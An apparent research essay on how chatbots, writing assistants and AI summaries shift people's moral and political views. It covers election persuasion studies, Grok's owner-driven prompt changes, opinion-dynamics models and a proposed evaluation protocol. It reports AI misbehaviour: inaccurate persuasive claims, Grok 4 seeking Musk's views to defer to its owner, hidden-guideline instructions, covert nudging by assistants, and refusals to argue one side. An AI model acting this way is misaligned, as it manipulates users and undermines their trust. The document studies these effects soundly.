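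Accounts of the smaller American figure differ, and Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts it at more than two points. Either way, people moved towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned their chatbot to support. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In the equation shift = a + bS + cF, these results are strong evidence that a, the effect of arguing for either side, is above zero for political preferences. Lyu and colleagues' results with opposing chatbots suggested the same for moral principles.

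In all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although both were told to be factual. An AI fact-checker identified this difference, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed it. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, compared it to the finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the pattern from their training text. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know".

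In the American experiment, the less accurate side was also less persuasive, as we would expect if truth had an advantage. But Harris voters may have been harder to persuade than Trump voters. Nor does the accuracy of a campaign's claims determine who deserved to win, since voters also disagree about what a president should value. By Waldron's figures, the Trump campaign could have made up the difference by talking to 2.6 times as many opponents.

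### Influence without open advocacy

Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An operator can also influence people while appearing only to help. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose writing assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to report that opinion afterwards.

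*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. As participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, an assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, always favoring one side. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

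Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants who had a biased AI assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had none. This was true even of participants who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers tried warning people before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the team, as quoted in Scientific American.

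People may see slanted AI text without asking a chatbot for anything. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of four debated topics. Readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support were closer to the summary's stance than those of people who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle.

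Value-laden framing can fail, though. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots appealed to particular values to argue for raising or lowering a budget. Moderates tended to move toward the chatbot's position. Liberals more often resisted arguments that appealed to national strength to justify more spending, and some people whose values clashed with the message moved away from the chatbot's position.

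A chatbot's disagreement also seems to matter more than its mere presence. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed. So did 31 per cent of those who talked to a balanced one, even though it wasn't pushing them in one direction. These percentages are rough because the study had only 83 participants in three groups.

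### What models favour by default

A model can lean towards one side even if nobody instructs it to. *IssueBench* (2025) measured this with about 2.5 million prompts, made by combining 3,916 ways of asking for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. On a subset of 20 issues, every model tested was closer to the opinions of American Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that, across the wider research, most larger models lean slightly left on average.

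The lean may come from the training text or from the people who rate replies. Moral argument theory suggests it could also arise because a model that looks for widely accepted reasons will find more of them on the liberal side of many issues. A lean doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because voters can be wrong too. But if most models have the same lean, switching between them won't protect users much from it.

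By October 2026, two leading models seemed to disagree sharply about candidates. Researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked them to pick one candidate, without hedging, in each of almost 500 American races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of its own, according to Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

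The researchers had used the API, which businesses use to build products on a model. The consumer apps did not choose, and OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple tricks got similar recommendations from the apps. The API results matter regardless, because a business that builds its own assistant may end up with a lean it did not choose.

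Grok's choices also seem to depend on what it looks up. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok drew partly on conservative sources, and that it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers took away its web access. An operator could therefore change a model's recommendations without retraining it, by changing which websites it searches. Convovo measured only what the models recommended, not how many voters would have followed the advice.

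### An owner's changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on his social network, X. Grok is the best-documented case of an operator changing a popular chatbot's political answers.

In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped using search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. If that is right, one person could change the answers everyone received, even without the owner's consent.

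In July 2025, Grok received new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

*The New York Times* tested the effect of such changes by recreating older versions of Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, then asking each version the same 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

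Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", yet on several of the most moral questions it moved further from what he seemed to want. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" also led to offensive statements that xAI had to withdraw. Lin and colleagues showed that a model reliably argues the side its prompt names, but if the prompt only describes an attitude, the model has to infer which positions follow from it.

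A model may also defer to its owner without being told to. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or Musk. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

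Later changes have been harder to explain. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with questions about abortion and guns, varying the user's political identity. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its first answers. By July, Grok 4.3 was taking a position straight away with 34 per cent of strongly liberal users, and it was also more willing to answer conservatives. The trend matches Musk's public statements, but an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so no one can repeat the test on it.

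An operator can also publish its model's writing as reference material, as xAI does with its encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia describe an Ohio governor's signing of an abortion ban. Wikipedia just reports the signing, while Grokipedia introduces him as a longstanding pro-life advocate. That description may well be accurate, but a classifier trained on political text rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly supporting conservatives and Wikipedia's as almost certainly not.

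### What the rules allow

Some developers publish rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and, by default, not to share its opinions on subjects such as abortion. Businesses that use Claude can change these defaults within limits. The constitution tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it wouldn't want to disclose as a warning sign. It also says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

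The 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, required them to describe the main views fairly when people disagree, but to answer plainly when almost everyone in the world would agree on a moral question, such as whether genocide is good. The rules allowed the models to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material designed to manipulate particular people or groups.

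These rules don't settle the hardest cases. Unlike genocide, factory farming divides many people, and a model that always gives both sides of that debate might help preserve a mistaken majority view. In 1780, a model that answered plainly only where nearly everyone agreed would have given a balanced discussion of slavery. But a model that argued for its own conclusions would give its developer far more influence over everybody's morals.

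Publishing a model's rules also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a system prompt for Grok 4 that instructs the model to seek a non-partisan viewpoint on subjective political questions, and not to mention its guidelines unless a user asks. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers can see little of how companies choose a model's settings or how often they change them.

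The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. It classifies AI designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, which imposes duties on the provider but does not ban the system.

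A chatbot that argues for meat-eating with true but selective facts would probably be legal under these provisions, because it deceives people only by omission and a changed opinion about pigs is hard to classify as significant harm to the person who holds it. The Act doesn't generally stop an operator from choosing which side its chatbot argues.

### Why operators may have less power than this suggests

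The effects of competing operators partly cancel out, even when one has a much larger audience. Suppose one chatbot moves people 10 points against factory farming and reaches 70 per cent of the audience, while an equally persuasive rival defends factory farming to the rest. Average opinion then moves only 4 points against it. If people choose chatbots that already agree with them, the effect may be even smaller. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting someone's preferred candidate strengthened that preference only slightly.

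People may not choose chatbots for their politics, though, so a chatbot's moral leanings could still spread because people find it useful. It is also unclear how often people ask chatbots about politics. Сизов cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots for election information. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, expects that getting people to talk to a campaigning chatbot outside an experiment will be very hard. But a writing assistant or search summary can expose people to political views even if they never start a political conversation. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, imagines someone asking about dinner and learning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

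Refusals also limit what deployers can do with a model. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that older chatbots often avoided political topics, with Google's the most cautious. Refusing protects people from a deployer's propaganda, but it also shifts power from the deployer to the developer, who decides what the model refuses.

Suspicion may be a better defence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with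 1.20 among people who saw no warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Twenty-two per cent of warned participants completely reversed their view, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

Warnings had failed in the writing-assistant study, perhaps because they didn't appeal to party loyalty, or because people are less inclined to argue with a suggestion than with an opponent. Even the successful warning left most of the chatbot's effect intact. Its protection was also misplaced, since ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. Suspicion based on party loyalty can block good arguments as easily as bad ones. More people may soon become suspicious, since JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, a claim that Molloy (2026) criticises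 in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*.

Real propaganda campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments got few likes, views or replies. But the operators also placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. Some of the Russian campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

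According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Their campaign shows that easily generated text doesn't guarantee an audience, but we can learn little from it about a company or government that controls a chatbot people already use every day.

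## Estimating the effect on a whole population

An experiment can show how much one conversation changes one person's views, but not what happens to a society in which millions of people talk to chatbots that mostly take the same side. A simple model can give a rough idea of that effect, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its inputs for a moral idea.

### Who argues, and how well

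Everyone holds either idea A, that people should accept some cost to reduce the suffering of farm animals, or idea B, that they needn't. In each round, each person has a probability m of discussing the subject with a chatbot. A fraction q of these conversations argue for A and the rest argue for B. A holder of B who hears the case for A switches with probability k_A, and a holder of A who hears the case for B switches with probability k_B. If p is the share of people who hold A, then

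change in p = m[q k_A(1 − p) − (1 − q)k_B p]

The population settles when as many people join A as leave it. Setting the change to zero gives the resting point:

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × (k_A/k_B)

The left side of the equation is the odds that a randomly chosen person holds A. On the right, q/(1 − q) reflects which side operators choose and how many people they reach, while k_A/k_B reflects how well each side persuades. The rate m cancels out, so extra conversations only bring the population to the same point sooner. Other models of opinion also settle at a stable point. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a 1968 result in which persistent outside sources pull a population to a single stable state that depends on those sources.

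| Share of AI conversations arguing for A (q) | How many times as persuasive A is (k_A/k_B) | Share who end up holding A (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.50 |

If the two ideas are equally persuasive and operators use the 90 per cent of conversations they control to promote one of them, 90 per cent of the population ends up holding it. An idea that is twice as persuasive as its rival but is promoted in only a tenth of the conversations ends up with 18 per cent. It would have to be nine times as persuasive to reach half the population.

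Advantages that large seem unlikely. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o moved people about 1.1 times as far when it argued against a theory as when it argued for one, and 2.4 times as far when it was also instructed to be accurate. If the same ratios applied to switching sides, a true claim argued for in a tenth of conversations would end up being believed by 11 or 21 per cent of the population, but nobody has such a ratio for moral ideas.

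The persuasiveness ratio has two parts:

k_A/k_B = (advantage from soundness) × (advantage from everything else)

"Everything else" includes expressive faces, a confident style and, if moral argument theory is right, the kinds of argument available. Suppose soundness makes A 1.5 times as persuasive as B, but B's appeal to thrift and habit halves that ratio to 0.75. With equal numbers of conversations on each side, 43 per cent of people end up holding A, the sound idea.

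Better persuaders could make soundness matter less. In the equation shift = a + bS + cF, suppose a is 5 points, b is 2 points and neither side has any extra appeal. The sound side then moves people 7 points and the other side 5, a ratio of 1.4. If a more skilful chatbot raises a to 20 and leaves b unchanged, the shifts are 22 and 20, a ratio of 1.1. If the chance of switching is proportional to the shift and both sides get equal time, the sound idea's share falls from 58 to 52 per cent.

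### Adding conversations between people

Suppose that people keep discussing morals with each other, and that each round of discussion moves 2 per cent of B's holders to A and 1 per cent of A's holders to B. Without AI, A's share settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 67 per cent. If chatbots also move another 2 per cent of A's holders to B in each round, and nobody from B to A, A's share settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02), or 40 per cent. A then loses its majority, although it is still twice as persuasive as B when people talk to each other.

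The number of AI conversations now affects where the population ends up as well as how fast it gets there. If the number doubles, A falls to 29 per cent. More AI conversations move the population away from where people would have settled by themselves and towards where the chatbots alone would have taken them.

AI speeds up moral change without changing where it ends only if chatbots and human conversation would lead to the same final split between A and B. For example, if chatbots move 4 per cent of B's holders to A and 2 per cent of A's holders to B each round, they have the same two-to-one ratio as human conversation. A still settles at 67 per cent, but the population covers half the remaining distance in about 7 rounds instead of 23.

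This treatment of human conversation is crude, because it moves the same percentage of people however rare an idea has become. In the first section's model, by contrast, a person had to meet a holder of A to be converted to it. Combining that rule with chatbots that move a share x of A's holders to B in each round gives

change in p = p(1 − p)(s_A − s_B) − xp

If s_A is 0.02 and s_B is 0.01, A settles at half the population when x is 0.005 and dies out when x is 0.01 or more. The chatbots that left A with 40 per cent in the earlier example would now eliminate it, because each lost supporter also leaves fewer people to argue for A.

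Other models have similar thresholds. *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (2025) proves that a stubborn population quickly agrees on a new opinion if the outside push toward it is above a critical strength, while under a weaker push only part of the population holds the new opinion for a long time. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) derives a tipping point beyond which a minority of AI agents that never change their opinion forces the rest of the group to adopt it. If human societies work like this, a small increase in one-sided AI persuasion could have very little effect or a very large one.

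### What the model leaves out

The model tracks only how many people hold each idea, which may be enough for some purposes. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) studied networks of language models and found that the mix of beliefs was enough to reproduce how far the group agreed, but predicting which agent would change its mind took more information. Several things the model leaves out could still change the answer for people.

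If half of all AI conversions soon wear off, k_A and k_B both halve and their ratio stays the same, so the result doesn't change in a world with only chatbots. When people also talk to each other, fading reduces the chatbots' influence, and A settles at 50 per cent instead of 40. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may outlast ordinary social influence, but their participants talked only to a chatbot. If sound ideas faded more slowly than unsound ones, their advantage would grow in proportion. Sound ideas would also gain if people who adopt them talk about them more, as the posts people wrote about conspiracy theories suggest they might.

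People also choose which chatbots to use. Suppose operators supply whatever is popular, so that the share of conversations arguing for A equals the share of people who hold it. Replacing q with p in the first equation gives

change in p = mp(1 − p)(k_A − k_B)

Now everyone eventually adopts the more persuasive idea, however small its advantage, because no operator keeps the balance fixed. If instead each person talks only to chatbots that already agree with her, nobody switches.

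An AI's benefit can even reverse when people choose whether to use it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that limits what its user can do, which makes the user's promise to cooperate believable. People who are willing to cooperate if others do can then do so. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so the share of willing cooperators shrinks over time until nobody adopts the AI. Cooperation can survive if people are free to refuse to deal with one another. The model covers evolving preferences rather than arguments, but it shows that an AI can improve its users' behaviour while making people like them rarer.

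The model also ignores who is connected to whom. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts without changing their meaning. The edits still tilted the opinions, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and the tilts were similar across developers. In a network, such an editor acts like an invisible neighbour whom everyone listens to. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the network multiplies the editor's initial bias by

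(1 − z)/[z + (1 − z)(1 − g)]

Here z is the weight people give to their own starting opinion, and g is the fraction of each opinion that survives editing. If z is 0.1 and g is 0.95, the bias grows about sixfold. If z is 0.5, it doesn't grow. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 per cent of whom used the editor, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The simulations used invented opinions and assumed that users accepted every edit.

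Operators can control such a tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the X feature in which Grok explains other people's posts, using 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the post 35 per cent of the time when it was pro-choice, and more than half the time when it was pro-life. The difference came mainly from a single guideline in X's published prompt, to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

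### Propaganda on a simulated platform

Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, simulated a video platform using simple computer programs to represent 10 AIs and 20 humans. Each program held a belief numbered from 0 to 9 and posted messages that didn't have to match it. The programs sometimes adopted beliefs they saw in messages, and an evolutionary algorithm favoured posting strategies that attracted views. The researchers could let the AIs post more often, adapt faster or get more help from the recommendation algorithm. They could also fix every AI's belief at 0 to represent propaganda for an extreme view.

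When the AIs had no advantages, they got about a third of the views, and 5 per cent of the humans ended up with belief 0. With every advantage and a fixed belief, the AIs got 84 per cent of the views, and 49 per cent of the humans ended up with belief 0. The figure was 48 per cent with a fixed belief alone, but only 10 per cent with all the other advantages and no fixed belief. In the population model's terms, q mattered more than m, since a large audience had much less effect than having ten agents that all promoted the same belief and never changed it.

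Propaganda worked best on humans who listened to few sources. It convinced 72 per cent of them when they never changed how much they trusted each source, and up to 85 per cent when they also believed only a few channels. In a larger simulation with 300 agents, beliefs were spread much more evenly. That is reassuring, but it also means the figure of about half depends on the size of the simulation and shouldn't be read as a forecast. None of the ten beliefs was correct, so the simulation can't show whether soundness would have protected anyone. Bossens and colleagues present it as a way to explore plausible mechanisms.

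### What survives when language models retell a story

Language models may have content biases of their own, which would favour some ideas even if operators were neutral. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested this in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked ChatGPT-3 to shorten stories from five earlier experiments with people, then to shorten its own summaries, and so on.

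In its summaries, the model kept the same kinds of detail that people do. It was more likely to keep a detail about a wife cooking for a dinner party than one about her going out for drinks, and more likely to keep bad events than good ones. When a man in the story took an old woman's bag, possibly to help her, the model usually described him as stealing it. The bias was small for gender stereotypes, at about 6 percentage points, and large for threats, at about 52. By analogy, a summary of the case against factory farms might keep the risk of a new disease and leave out the pigs' boredom.

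Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model picked up these biases from text that people had already filtered through the same biases. But they tested one model from January 2023 with one prompt, and *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) notes that another study found a strong bias, absent in people, towards factual information.

A newer model also handled emotion differently. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass messages along chains of 100 steps, telling it to share the important parts. The most emotional post dropped in intensity from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. A moral idea that relies on outrage or pity might therefore spread less well when AI systems relay it than when people do.

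Their test of competing arguments is more relevant to moral persuasion. The messages contained four arguments about a policy, one strong and one weak on each side. After 100 steps, 25 per cent of the strong arguments' content remained, compared with 14 per cent for the weak ones. Neither side's arguments did consistently better. When a message contained only one argument, strength made little difference, so the weak arguments did worse mainly because of the competition.

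"Strong" meant persuasive to people, so this may not be good news for sound ideas. In a dispute about allowing apartment buildings, the strong arguments were about the cost of housing and the character of the neighbourhood. The weak ones were about carbon emissions and local democracy, which come to mind less readily. New moral ideas usually start as considerations that few people think of, and such considerations may still be correct.

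The chains also lost variety. A message that set out three perspectives on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one (0.91). Every chain began with an acknowledgement that each approach involved trade-offs, but only 59 per cent still had it at the end. People who read the relayed messages found them more credible and polished than the originals, but less balanced. Few real messages pass through 100 models, but most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

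### When a chatbot repeats people's beliefs back to them

A society can also lose variety in its beliefs through a feedback loop. If many people tell a chatbot that fishing is harmless, and the developer trains the next version on conversations like theirs, that version may tell them that fishing is harmless. They take this as independent support and become more confident, which affects the version after that. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench beliefs, including false ones, until contrary evidence can hardly shift them.

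In their mathematical model, users try to estimate some unknown number. They each make their own noisy measurements and also consult one AI, which learns from all of them. Let the AI give each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and let each user give the AI's a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means full trust. If

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the loop amplifies itself, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Below that threshold, everyone's own measurements eventually lead to the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it.

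The threshold is surprisingly low, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each source less weight as groups grow, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop. The model also assumes a true value that everyone can measure. That assumption fits a question such as how many fish die in nets, but it fits a moral question only if people have some independent access to moral truth. Without that access, the loop could still make people more confident, but nothing would correct them if they were wrong.

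Their simulation used 100 copies of a language model, which repeatedly revised their opinions after consulting an "authority" that summarised what they all thought. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. The choice of language model may strongly affect such results. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), simulated people running on Llama mostly drifted towards agreeing with a statement, while those running on Gemma stayed split about evenly between the extremes throughout. Either group's behaviour may reflect the model more than it reflects people.

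Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. People might also ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without holding fewer moral views.

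Personal assistants could slow moral change in a different way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled an assistant that learns its user's values and then draws her back towards them. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and with them the values that would serve people best. The user falls behind by

lag = (speed of change ÷ speed of learning) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ speed at which it updates)

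The assistant doubles the user's lag when its pull on her equals its own updating speed, as in the model's standard settings. If the assistant updates five times more slowly, the lag is six times as long as it would be without an assistant. The user may not notice the lag, because she and the assistant still agree. If institutions follow public opinion, they slow down as well.

Tomašev and colleagues also found that a fixed set of values chosen by a developer pulls different communities together, even if they have little influence on each other. They assume that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, but say they don't mean this as an ethical claim. Their results follow from the equations, not from observations of real users.

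### Why variety matters even if the favoured idea is sound

Even if operators favour a sound idea on one question, a general pattern of eliminating rival ideas can do harm, because operators will favour ideas on many questions. If they have a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, they have only a 35 per cent chance of being right on all ten, and any mistaken idea will seem as sound to them as the others.

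Such a mistake is easier to correct if some people still hold rival ideas. In the first section's model, concern for animals started at 1 per cent of the population and took about 230 rounds to reach half. Starting at 10 per cent, it would have taken about 110. If nobody had held it, it would never have spread unless somebody thought of it again, and neither that model nor the one with chatbots includes that possibility.

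Variety can also improve a group's judgement when some of its members are further from the truth. Tomašev and colleagues cite a theorem by Scott Page:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose 100 hens on a farm are lame, and two inspectors guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, but their average guess is 105, with a squared error of 25. If the second inspector defers to the first, who is the better judge, both will say 80. The second inspector's guess is then closer to the truth, but the squared error of the average rises from 25 to 400. The theorem applies to a moral question only if it has a right answer and people's views can be averaged, for example when they decide how much to spend on better housing for hens.

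Circumstances can also change which idea is sound. Eating meat may have been easy to justify where people had no other good source of protein, and much harder once they did. If a whole society had been persuaded that eating meat was justified, when that was true, nobody would be left to point out that the reasons no longer applied.

Keeping every idea popular would have drawbacks too. People can understand why slavery was wrong without a tenth of the population defending it. Bossens and colleagues also regard some agreement as healthy in a culture, but warn that a complete lack of variety leads to dogmatic thinking. An idea that turns out to be right can recover only if a few people understand the case for it well enough to make it to others, and those others are willing to listen.

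## Designing a test and safeguards that favour sound ideas

An evaluator can test whether a chatbot favours sound moral ideas by running the experiment missing from the published studies. It would require more participants than most of those studies had, but no new technology.

### A protocol

1. Choose about 60 moral questions on which people are unsure, such as whether shops should stop selling live lobsters. Before collecting any data, publish which side of each question counts as sound, and by what standard. If two reasonable standards disagree, record both verdicts and report the results under each.
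2. Have the model argue each side ten times, and replace any question on which it refuses or argues half-heartedly. Ask independent raters how appealing each side's arguments are.
3. Randomly assign each participant to one of four conversations. The model argues for the sound side, argues for the other side under the same instructions, sets out both sides, or talks about something unrelated.
4. Ask for a rating from 0 to 100 before the conversation, straight after it and a month later. At the last session, also ask participants to judge new cases without a chatbot's help.
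5. Invite participants to write to a stranger about the question, record who does, and measure whether the stranger's rating changes.

Step 4 uses new cases because a person's beliefs can change without their judgement improving, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found. Step 5 is included because ratings are a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Telling the model to use information increased its effect on attitudes but not on actions.

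To analyse the ratings, count every change as movement towards the sound side. Then

advantage of the sound side = change after the sound case + change after the other case − 2 × change after neutral chat

Suppose people move 9 points towards the sound side after hearing the case for it, 5 points away after hearing the opposite case, and 1 point towards it after a neutral chat. Relative to the neutral group, the sound case moved people 8 points and the opposite case 6, so the advantage is 2. Without the neutral group, the evaluator would have calculated 4. This advantage equals b, the bonus for being right, only if the two sides are equally appealing, which is why step 2 includes raters. As a further check, if the advantage is real, the group that heard both sides should end up closer to the sound side than the neutral group does.

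### How many people and how many questions

To compare two groups of equal size, an evaluator needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 comes from choosing 80 per cent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points, she needs 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 9, or about 700 people per group. If only 70 per cent of participants return after a month, she needs to recruit about 1,000 per group.

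A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. The margins of error in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) imply roughly that figure for 1,500 British adults. Most of the variations in *Just the facts* had between 127 and 164 participants, too few to detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

Groups of 700 are enough to show that one conversation moves people 3 points more than another. Detecting a 3-point advantage for the sound side takes about 2,100 people in each of the three groups, or 6,300 in total, because the calculation combines all three averages and counts the neutral group's average twice. Making the neutral group twice as large as each of the others reduces the total to about 5,600.

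Adding participants can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose the advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 8 points, because some sound views are easier to defend than others. Then the evaluator needs about 56 questions to detect an average advantage of 3 points, even with unlimited participants.

### Results that could mislead

- The model may refuse one side more often. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test runs, GPT-5.6 Terra declined five times out of ten to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It argued every time once they had changed the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax". That fixed the refusals, but it also made the position easier to defend.
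- The model may argue better for the side it already favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* *Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive on the side they had chosen when simply asked. If a developer trained the model to share the evaluator's standard, this would look like an advantage for soundness. Repeating the test with models that lean in different directions would help.
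- Ratings of argument quality may not correct for this. In the same study, another AI model rated the arguments against a model's own leaning as clearer and more relevant, although they had been less persuasive.
- The order of the two sides may matter. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, so half the participants should hear the sound side first.
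- Unequal dropout or lopsided starting ratings can distort the comparison, so the evaluator should publish both for each group.

### Letting people hear both sides

An operator could also change the conversation to give sound ideas a better chance. An instruction to be accurate did this for factual claims, but it can't determine which true considerations matter most. Hearing the other side might help, because a listener who had been told only that lobster fishing supports coastal towns would then learn how lobsters react to boiling water.

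A single chatbot can argue both sides, or two can debate each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. They expected it to be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Early results were mixed. In a 2022 study, short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. In a 2023 study, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without such a hidden text, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

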